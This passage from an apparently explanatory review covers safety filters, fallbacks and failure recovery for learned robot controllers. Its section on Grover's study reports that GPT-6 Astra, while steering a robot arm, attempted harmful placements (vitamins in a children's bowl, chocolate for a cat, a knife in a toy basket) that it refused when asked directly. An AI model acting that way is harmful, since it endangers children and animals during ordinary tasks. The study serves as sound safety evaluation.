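The fall from 36% to 20% could still be luck, since chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten. In one recorded failure, the value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier gave a negative score only at step 28, when they had fallen.

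The third test used a physical arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recordings, of which 1,000 showed random motions, 150 showed safe lifts and 150 showed spills. The controller learned from deliberately bad demonstrations, in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the candy inside.

This controller spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and 4 of 15 with it, a 63.6% reduction. A difference of seven runs would arise by chance about 3% of the time. Three of the four remaining spills involved a single Skittle, whereas the unfiltered controller often lost about 85% of the bag. The researchers excluded runs in which the robot failed to grasp the bag, so these figures don't measure benign failures. A well-trained controller lifted the bag in all 15 runs and spilled one Skittle, both with and without the same filter.

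### When the world model is wrong

The Skittles filter also prevented spills from green and purple bags, and from a red bag on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of classic and peanut M&Ms, which are stiffer and have contents of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder recognized the bags as similar, but the world model had learned only how a Skittles bag moves.

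The latent state may also leave out the property that determines whether a state is safe. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a safe state and an unsafe one can share the same latent state, so the filter treats them alike. If a full mug and an empty one look the same to the cameras, the filter must either restrict how the robot moves both or risk letting it spill the full one.

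Gaps in the training data can make a filter too cautious or too permissive. When a car's world model was trained on data with no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings in which a car never entered one of two forbidden areas. When they used it to predict the result of driving into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relies on this prediction would allow the drive.

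### Treating uncertainty as a failure

Seo and colleagues' remedy, called UNISafe, is to treat a very uncertain prediction as a failure in its own right. They train several small networks, five for the robot arm, to predict the next latent state. The networks usually agree about familiar actions and disagree about unfamiliar ones. Their measure of disagreement, u, leaves out ordinary randomness that all the networks predict. The new safety score is

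min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive constant. If ε is 2, u is 2.5 and κ is 1, the score is at most −0.5, even if the classifier gives the state 0.9. The filter then steers away from uncertain states in the same way as it steers away from spills.

Conformal prediction sets the uncertainty threshold ε from familiar runs held out of training. For each run, it uses the uncertainty level that only a small share of the run's steps exceed. Like other conformal thresholds, ε limits false alarms in familiar conditions but not missed hazards.

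In a test where the car's training data contained no failures, UNISafe recognized 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. With the threshold raised by 0.3, it recognized only 43% of unsafe states. The test favored the method because the unfamiliar area was also the forbidden one.

A harder simulated test required an arm to pull the middle block from a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each row covers 1,000 starting positions:

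| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Neither | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe, counting ordinary randomness too | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe cut failures by a third compared with the ordinary filter, but it overrode the controller about five times as often and left more tasks unfinished. It can't distinguish unfamiliar actions that are dangerous from those that are harmless. In another test with the car, Seo and colleagues had to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the mapped area, where driving was harmless but unfamiliar. They used the car's true position to do this, which a robot with only cameras wouldn't have.

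A physical robot arm replayed 50 recorded Jenga attempts in which the tower had collapsed. The tower fell less often with UNISafe than with the ordinary filter.

### When the predictions agree and are still wrong

Networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone in which a simulated car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The predictions of UNISafe's networks still agreed, so its uncertainty estimate stayed below the threshold, and the car hit an obstacle.

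Cao and Bansal instead measure the world model's errors as they happen. At each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one inferred from the new camera image. It uses Gibbs and Candès's adaptive conformal rule to set a radius based on recent errors, then searches for the lowest value within that radius of the next predicted state. If the predicted state has a value of 0.5 but the lowest value within the radius is 0.1, the filter uses 0.1 and overrides the command.

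Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. When they changed the timing or delayed the images, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often stalled because it treated so many states as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter completed the most tasks.

Their physical experiment used 480 replayed runs in which an arm tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. With delayed images, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the other filters. The only violation they counted was a tomato on the floor, which also meant the task had failed, so the experiment can't show how the filter handles runs that complete the task unsafely. The method also can't correct for an error until it has observed one, which may be too late if the first error is the spill itself.

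A filter can prepare for bad outcomes during training instead. An ordinary latent filter averages over predicted futures, so it scores an action with a 90% chance of a value of 0.8 and a 10% chance of −0.9 at 0.63, and allows it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) trains a second network to change each prediction in the most harmful way that is still plausible. The paper's filter, LUCID, then judges the action by that outcome.

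In simulation, an arm had to slide one block off another and onto a third, with hidden changes in mass, friction and bounciness. A diffusion policy failed 42% of the time without a filter, 40% with the ordinary latent filter and 24% with LUCID. Without the requirement that bad outcomes resemble the training data, the robot never completed the task. On a physical arm serving a fried egg from a spatula, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13% across three spatula surfaces. A latent filter prevents whatever outcomes are labeled as failures, and here those included turning the egg upside down, which few people would call a safety violation.

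### One filter for many constraints

Each of these filters guards against a fixed set of hazards, and an engineer has to retrain it to add another. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* tests a single filter that also takes a written constraint, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter uses the part of π0.5 that processes images and text, so it can assign the same scene a different value under a different constraint.

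The table gives results from 50 simulated scenes per task. The nominal controllers ignored the constraints by design. Success in the wiping task is the share of dirt removed.

| Filter | Collisions, placing a block | Success, placing a block | Collisions, wiping | Success, wiping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 100% | 84% | 62% |
| One per constraint, from images | 56% | 54% | 58% | 6% |
| One for all constraints, from images | 46% | 40% | 72% | 6% |
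| One for all constraints, from true positions | 46% | 60% | 48% | 9% |

The general filter still let the arm hit a forbidden object in almost half of the block-placing runs and nearly three quarters of the wiping runs. The small reduction in the wiping task could be due to chance, and the robot removed almost none of the dirt. A distance-based filter like those in the previous section would suit these tasks better if the robot can locate the objects.

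The filter did respond to the constraint's wording. When steered towards an object in the block-placing scenes, the arm touched it in 26% of runs if the constraint named that object and in 74% if it didn't. With objects absent from the filter's training, these figures were 52% and 60%, so the wording made much less difference. The constraints covered only avoiding objects and picking up blocks in the right order. A constraint such as "don't spill the coffee" would need a new set of failure labels.

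Vision-language models can't yet supply those labels reliably. The same study tested eleven of them on 250 images of failures and 250 of safe moments. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, flagged 56.4% of the failures and 4.8% of the safe images. Another model flagged 85.6% of the failures but also almost two thirds of the safe images.

### TAIL-Safe and task success

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) describes a filter that needs no world model. It combines three scores: whether the target object is in view, whether the scene resembles the demonstrations, and whether the gripper is well placed to grasp the object. These scores do not measure harm. One network learns how much weight to give each score at each stage, using recordings labeled by whether the whole run succeeded. A second network estimates the lowest combined score for the rest of the run. If the estimate is negative,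 the filter adjusts the command in small steps until the estimate is positive.

To collect failures without risking the robot, Ahmed and Begum built a visual copy of the scene from 100 photographs, which took about 20 minutes. They ran the controller in it about 500 times per task while moving objects and adding noise. They tested the physical robot on picking up a candy and putting an object in a bowl, running each task 50 times with the filter and 50 times without. On both tasks, the success rate was between 20% and 25% without the filter and 100% with it. The baseline figures must be approximate, because 25% of 50 runs is not a whole number. By the rule of three, 50 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%.

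These results apply when objects move at most 5 cm and turn at most 30 degrees. Even within these limits, the visual copy predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures on the real robot.

Ahmed and Begum aim for "task success assurance", meaning that the robot will carry out the task as it learned to. In their example, a robot picking up a glass will never break it because of a bad grasp. Preventing failed grasps prevents some harm, but dropping a glass and missing it count as the same kind of failure in the score.

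The filter can also allow an unsafe success. If the arm pushes past a person's hand towards a mug that is visible, familiar and easy to grasp, all three scores may stay high. TAIL-Safe therefore guards against benign and safety-violating failures without distinguishing between them, so an engineer still needs a separate filter for harm.

### Asking about harm before the first motion

In some tasks, the instruction is hazardous even though every motion is gentle. Grover (2026), in *Refuses When Asked, Complies When Acting*, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in control of a small robot arm and gave it three harmful instructions: to put vitamin tablets in a children's snack bowl, chocolate on a cat's plate, and a knife in a toy basket. The control software repeatedly sent the model two camera images and prompted it for the next motion towards the user's goal. The software limited the arm's speed and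 range but never prompted the model to judge whether the robot should carry out the instruction.

Over five attempts at each task, the model refused none of the 15 instructions. It attempted the harmful action every time and completed it four times, three times with the vitamins and once with the chocolate. The other attempts ended because the arm couldn't manage the motion, so a more capable robot would probably have done more harm. The model could end an attempt by calling the function "give_up", but the software described this as an option for goals that can't be achieved. In 464 calls to the model, the recorded reasoning and notes mentioned the potential harm only three times.

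Grover then gave the same model the images from the start of each attempt and asked whether it would carry out the instruction. The model declined all 15 harmful instructions and none of 15 harmless ones, such as putting the knife on a cutting board. With so few trials, the true refusal rate could be as low as about 80% for harmful instructions and as high as 20% for harmless ones, but the difference between the two is still far too large to be chance.

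An engineer could add this check with one extra question before the robot moves. Grover tested it on recorded images rather than in a live control loop, and did not test whether a safety reminder in the original prompt would work just as well. The check also can't detect a hazard that arises during the run, such as a child reaching into the basket.

All three harmful instructions named both the object and the place that made it dangerous, and the model gave the same answers without the images. So the experiment doesn't show whether the check would work for "put the knife beside the kettle" when the power cable there is visible only in the image. A controller such as π0.5 outputs motions rather than answers, so an engineer would need a separate model to answer the question.

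### Testing a filter on hazards it has not learned

A latent filter combines a learned world model, a learned classifier and a learned value, and an error in any of them can allow harm. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that these possible errors leave their filter without a formal guarantee. Even with a perfect value calculation, the filter would cover only the hazards represented in its training data. UNISafe's conformal guarantee covers only its detector of unfamiliar predictions. The survey by Kim and colleagues describes latent filters as useful empirical safeguards without strict analytic guarantees. Operators therefore have to rely on measured violation rates.

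To measure how a filter handles a new hazard, an engineer should remove every example of that hazard from the data used to train the world model and classifier and to set the thresholds. For the mug task, the training data could include spills from mugs and glasses, with soup bowls appearing only in the test. The M&Ms test shows why the new objects should differ in motion as well as appearance. The test should also include changes the cameras cannot see, such as a heavier liquid or a slippery gripper.

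Replaying the same commands with and without the filter makes the comparison fairer. Seo and Bajcsy replayed 100 successful recordings of a person steering the simulated arm, each with 20 combinations of mass, friction and bounciness:

| Filter | Recordings with no failure in any of the 20 conditions | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 33% | 47% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 11% | 31% | 40% |
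| LUCID | 77% | 34% | 11% |
| LUCID without the limit on unfamiliar outcomes | 90% | 5% | 6% |

The last row has the fewest failures, but the robot hardly ever finished its task. Even with LUCID, more than half of the runs ended in neither success nor failure.

Replays can hide this problem because the recorded commands continue regardless of what the filter does. Cao and Bansal found that UNISafe stalled when a live controller had to respond to its corrections, but not in their replays. An engineer should also test the filter with the real controller running, and include harmless changes such as a new tablecloth to see how often the filter intervenes unnecessarily.

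Even if a filter prevents all 20 spills in independent trials with soup bowls, it could still miss up to 14% of similar spills.

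## Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

An alarm is useful only if the fallback, what the robot does instead of its task, is safe. If a predictor warns that the arm is about to hit the person's hand, moving the arm away must not spill coffee on the laptop. The fallback therefore needs as much testing as the alarm.

The usual aim is to turn a violating failure into a benign one. For example, the mug ends up on the table instead of the shelf, but nobody gets burned. A bad fallback can do the opposite, such as when a false alarm freezes the arm while it is pouring.

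### Five fallbacks and what they need

| Fallback | What it needs | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A robot and load that are safe when still | The arm keeps pressing, or the mug keeps pouring |
| Retreat | A clear path back and a firm grip | The elbow or the held object hits something |
| Put the object down | A free, level surface within reach | The robot sets a hot pan on a laptop |
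| Switch to a simpler controller | A state from which that controller can keep the robot safe | The switch comes too late |
| Ask a person | A safe way to wait, and somebody paying attention | The harm happens before the person answers |

An engineer can combine these responses. For example, the arm could level the mug, back away from the hand and then ask for help. Retracing its path is usually sensible because the arm has just passed through that space safely, but somebody may have reached into it since.

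The fourth option is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller, such as a VLA model, normally controls the robot. A simpler one, which engineers can analyze fully, takes over when the robot is about to leave the set of states from which the simpler controller can keep it safe. Engineers then don't have to prove anything about the complex controller. Unlike a filter that adjusts single commands, Simplex hands over control completely.

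Suppose the simpler controller only brakes, and the arm is the earlier one, which needs 0.25 m to stop from 1 m/s and must stay 0.3 m from a still hand. If the switching rule runs ten times a second, the arm can travel another 0.1 m before the next check, so the switch has to happen at 0.65 m from the hand. If it happens at 0.5 m, the simpler controller will brake exactly as the engineers proved it would, but the arm will still stop only 0.25 m from the hand.

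The proof also assumes that the sensors have detected the hand. Braking is easy to analyze, but a controller that can put a full mug down on a cluttered table may be almost as hard to verify as the VLA model it replaces.

Some newer systems switch to a more capable controller instead of a simpler one. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) describes one system that hands over to a stronger learned controller, and another that moves the robot back towards a state it had already verified as safe. A stronger controller may finish more tasks, but it has no proof of safety.

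### Whether the warning is long enough

A fallback works only if

warning time > reaction delay + time to reach a safe state

The reaction delay covers taking an image, computing the score, waiting for the next decision and sending the command. An arm that brakes from 1 m/s at 2 m/s² takes 0.5 seconds to reach a safe state. The table adds this braking time to several reaction delays. The first and third delays are invented, and the others come from systems described earlier.

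| What raises the alarm | Delay | Warning needed |
|---|---|---|
| A small predictor running ten times a second | 0.1 s | 0.6 s |
| SafeLoop, which decides about once a second | Up to 1 s | Up to 1.5 s |
| A person watching the arm | 2 s | 2.5 s |
| The GPT-4o check in Sentinel | 14 s | 14.5 s |

The alarm has to sound at a greater distance if a hand is moving toward the arm. With the small predictor, the arm travels 0.35 m before it stops, and a hand approaching at 1 m/s travels 0.6 m in the same time, so they must be at least 0.95 m apart when the alarm sounds to avoid contact.

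The average warning time can be long enough for a fallback even when many alarms come too late. If half of the alarms come 1.2 seconds before contact and half come 0.2 seconds before, the average is 0.7 seconds. With a fallback that needs 0.6 seconds, the arm would still hit the hand half the time.

### When stopping causes harm

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three kinds of stop. A category 0 stop cuts the power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop slows the motors to a halt under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop also slows them to a halt under control but leaves the power on.

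A humanoid robot balances by constantly adjusting its joints, so it may fall if the power goes off, possibly onto the person who pressed the stop button. To avoid falling, it would have to sit or kneel before losing power, which takes longer than braking an arm and so requires an earlier warning. Leaving the power on keeps the robot upright only if its balancing software still works.

An arm that has trapped somebody's fingers against a cupboard will keep pressing if it holds its position. Cutting the power may not free the fingers either, because many arms have brakes that then lock the joints. The arm has to back off or go slack. A mug that has already tipped will keep pouring after any of the three stops, so the arm has to turn it upright before stopping.

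Standards for industrial robots developed around machines that don't fall over. The main one, ISO 10218, got a new edition in 2025. A proposal published by BSI, Britain's national standards body, notes that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of mobility and that the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, would fill this gap. It covers robots that have legs, wheels or other means of moving and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Development began in July 2025, according to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* by Novanta, a company in the working group. By June 2026 the standard was a committee draft, with wider votes still to come. It applies only to workplaces that bar or restrict public access.

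ISO's standard for robots in homes and shops, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, had reached its final draft by then and will replace a 2014 edition. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that China's industry ministry opened a consultation in December on plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including one on mechanical safety. Because these are only plans to write standards, engineers can't yet use them to decide how a humanoid should stop.

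### Rejecting a hazardous chunk before it starts

The timing is easier if the robot checks a motion before beginning it. Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, published in November, built this check into a world action model. In simulation, it works as follows:

1. The controller proposes a chunk of 16 commands, which would take 0.96 seconds.
2. The controller's own video model predicts what the cameras would show at the end of that chunk.
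3. A small network called Safe-Guard reads the current images, the predicted images, the robot's position and the commands. It gives a risk score to each command and to the chunk as a whole, and uses the highest.
4. If that score is below a threshold, the robot carries out the chunk. Otherwise it keeps its grip, moves back towards the place where the last accepted chunk began, and proposes a new chunk. After three rejections in a row, it stops.

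The check adds 32 milliseconds to a decision that otherwise takes 92.

Safe-Guard was trained on 25,434 short recordings, 7,392 of them hazardous. The researchers made most of the hazardous ones by altering good demonstrations, for example by lowering the gripper's target into the table or loosening its grip. The labels record physical events such as unintended contacts, drops and a knife touching a hand. A failed task doesn't count as a hazard, so Safe-Guard predicts safety violations and not benign failures.

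Safe-Guard's scores also show why checking in advance matters. In the hazards it detected, the first command with a risky score came an average of 6.1 commands, or about 0.37 seconds, before the harmful event. A monitor that waited for that command would be too late to stop an arm moving at 1 m/s or to complete a retreat, which took 1.4 seconds on average after false alarms.

Shan and colleagues ran 400 simulated trials with and without Safe-Guard, using new scenes from four tasks that were in its training data:

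| | No check | Safe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with a hazard | 108 (27.0%) | 39 (9.8%) |
| First hazard was a contact | 52 | 14 |
| First hazard was a loss of support, such as a drop | 56 | 25 |
| Task success | 78.5% | 81.8% |

A collision check that used the exact shape of every object prevented more contacts when set to reject chunks equally often, with contacts remaining in 11 trials. But drops and similar events still occurred in 49 trials, because geometry alone isn't enough to predict whether a grip will hold.

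Safe-Guard rejected 146 of the 178 hazardous chunks that the controller proposed (82.0%) and 520 of 9,758 safe chunks (5.3%). Hazardous chunks were so rare that 78% of rejections were false alarms. That is tolerable here because the robot only makes a short retreat after a false alarm, whereas calling a person each time would soon become impractical.

In a smaller test with varied scenes, Safe-Guard reduced hazardous trials from 27.5% to 10.0%. Random rejections at the same rate reduced them only to 25.0%, so the robot has to retreat at the right moments, not just often.

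For each of the 39 trials that still had a hazard, the researchers returned the simulator to a saved state and asked whether the same hazard would occur if the robot held still:

| What the replay showed | Trials |
|---|---|
| The accepted chunk caused the hazard, and holding still would have prevented it | 22 |
| The hazard also occurred with the robot holding still | 12 |
| The hazard began during a retreat or a stop | 2 |
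| Unclear | 3 |

In the 12 trials in the second row, stopping would have come too late because an earlier chunk had already set up the hazard, for instance by placing an object that later tipped over. Even a perfect detector that looked one chunk ahead left hazards in 3.8% of the trials with varied scenes. Preventing these hazards would require predicting further ahead or using a more active fallback, such as steadying the object.

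There were 666 rejections, and only two hazards began during a retreat or a stop, so the fallback itself rarely caused harm. The hazard count may be slightly low because it includes only the first hazard in each trial. After a retreat, the controller often proposed a similar chunk again, and the 178 hazardous proposals came from only 105 trials.

Safe-Guard did worse on four tasks missing from its training data. A retrained version reduced hazardous trials on these tasks from 29.8% to 17.3% and detected 61.5% of the hazardous chunks.

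On a physical arm, the researchers set up 60 hazardous scenes, such as a bottle in the arm's path or a cup near the table's edge. After further training on 196 recordings from that arm, Safe-Guard cut the number of runs with a hazard from 43 to 6. Completed tasks rose from 18 to 44, so the retreats often led to a finished task instead of a benign failure. Safe-Guard raised false alarms in 3 of 60 harmless scenes. The results are good evidence about hazards involving objects such as bottles and cups, but little evidence about injuries to people, because none of the scenes tested contact with a person and the validation data contained only 15 examples of dangers such as a knife near a hand.

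### Getting back to the task

The main purpose of a fallback is to prevent harm to people. Operators also want the robot to finish its task, which is often much harder.

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured when recovery is still possible. They saved the state of a simulated run at regular points, then returned to each one and tried two responses several times. The first let the controller continue. The second used a fixed script in which the robot froze, lowered and released any held object, and pulled back before the controller tried again.

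Of the 66 OpenVLA-OFT failures examined in altered scenes, only 14 had a saved point from which simply continuing gave an estimated success rate of at least 50%. With the script also available, the number rose to 34. But in other conditions, the script made recovery less likely. Whether an alarm comes in time therefore depends on the fallback as well as the predictor.

The same researchers calculated when stopping and restarting saves time. With the stronger controllers, even a detector that spotted every failure immediately would waste more time than it saved if its false-alarm rate exceeded 2.0% to 3.3%. That calculation leaves out injuries, and preventing them can justify far more false alarms.

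*Body and Soul* presents RoboHarness-Zero, which uses GPT-6 Astra to supervise a VLA model in simulated kitchens. If the robot stops making progress, the supervisor rewords the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, such as two missed grasps, the supervisor can move the arm itself for a limited time before handing control back. Supervision raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5% across 200 scenes. The supervised robot succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes that the VLA model had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 that the model had solved alone.

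The paper identifies physical recovery as the main bottleneck. In 80 runs supervised by another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the robot recovered from only 11 of 35 failed attempts at a skill. In three of the 11 lost scenes, a corrective grasp missed and the software then kept the gripper closed, so the robot couldn't try again. Waiting for the supervising model took up 87% of the running time. A simulator can pause during that wait, but a real mug would keep leaking.

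*Body and Soul* also cites a 2026 study by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted a VLA model's failures early but found that none of four interventions reliably made it succeed more often. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) gives a more encouraging example. Its predictor raised an alarm before a simulated arm could put a bowl in the wrong side of a drainer. A hand-written correction moved the gripper to the other side, and the run succeeded. This proof of concept shows that a well-timed correction can work, but doesn't measure how often it does.

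Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERO-RECOVER*, tested recovery on a larger scale. They collected 2,178 situations that arose when learned controllers failed at simulated LIBERO tasks, then tested six models on them. The table gives the lowest and highest recovery rates of any model on any of the four groups of tasks:

| What recovery requires | Recovery rate |
|---|---|
| Trying the same action again | 7.4% to 56.9% |
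| Adapting the action, because the object has moved slightly | 3.6% to 41.9% |
| Restoring the object first, for example by turning a bowl upright | 4.2% to 35.2% |
| Clearing away something else that now blocks the task | 0% to 12.4% |

On the largest group of tasks, no model recovered when something else blocked the way. Seven of the 16 rates for π0 and OpenVLA-OFT are identical, which may be a copying error, but the other models show a similar pattern.

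Shorter action chunks helped, probably because the controller got feedback on its actions sooner. Training on recorded recoveries helped only a little, raising OpenVLA-OFT's recovery rate on the largest group from 19.3% to 23.6%.

Liu and colleagues also saw models repeat a failed action until they had made the situation worse. For example, a robot that has missed a mug once might knock it over on the third try. An engineer should therefore limit retries, as WAtcher does, and choose a fallback first by how many violations it prevents and then by how many tasks it saves.

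### Limiting the harm in advance

Some failures give no warning. If a gripper suddenly loses power, no fallback will catch the mug it was holding. But the robot can move beforehand in a way that makes such a failure less harmful. Nguyen and colleagues describe a robot carrying a bottle of hot water down a hallway. If it holds the bottle on the side away from a person and then drops it, the water spills on the floor instead of scalding them.

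They express this as a cost that a motion planner can minimize:

total cost = cost of the motion + w × sum of (chance of harm if the robot fails × severity)

The sum covers everything the robot could harm at each point on its route, and w sets the weight of harm relative to path length. Suppose a dropped mug has a 50% chance of hitting a person on one route and a 5% chance on another, and the severity is 10. Taking the second route reduces the expected harm from 5 to 0.5, so it may be worth taking even if it is moderately longer.

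Nguyen and colleagues tested the formula on four paths for a simulated arm carrying an object over a table. They estimated the chance of harm from how much the carried object overlapped each thing below it, seen from above. They then simulated each path 60 times, with a 25% chance of a drop in each run:

| Path | Motion cost | Predicted harm | Total cost, w = 1 | Harm in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
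| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The formula correctly identified the safest and the most harmful path. But it rated path 1 as slightly safer than path 3, even though path 1's simulated harm was about eight times higher. With only about 15 drops per path, some of that gap may be due to chance. Overlap seen from above also can't show where an object will bounce or roll.

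The choice of path also depends on the weight w. With w at 1, a planner would choose path 2, the most harmful of the four. Raising w to 1.5 would make it choose path 3, which caused far less harm in the simulation and has a travel cost only 6% higher.

For the mug task, an engineer could apply the same idea without a planner by routing the arm away from the person and the laptop and keeping the mug low. Slowing the arm from 1 m/s to 0.5 m/s would halve its braking time and cut its braking distance from 25 cm to about 6 cm. If the gripper then lost power, the coffee would most likely spill on a bare part of the table.
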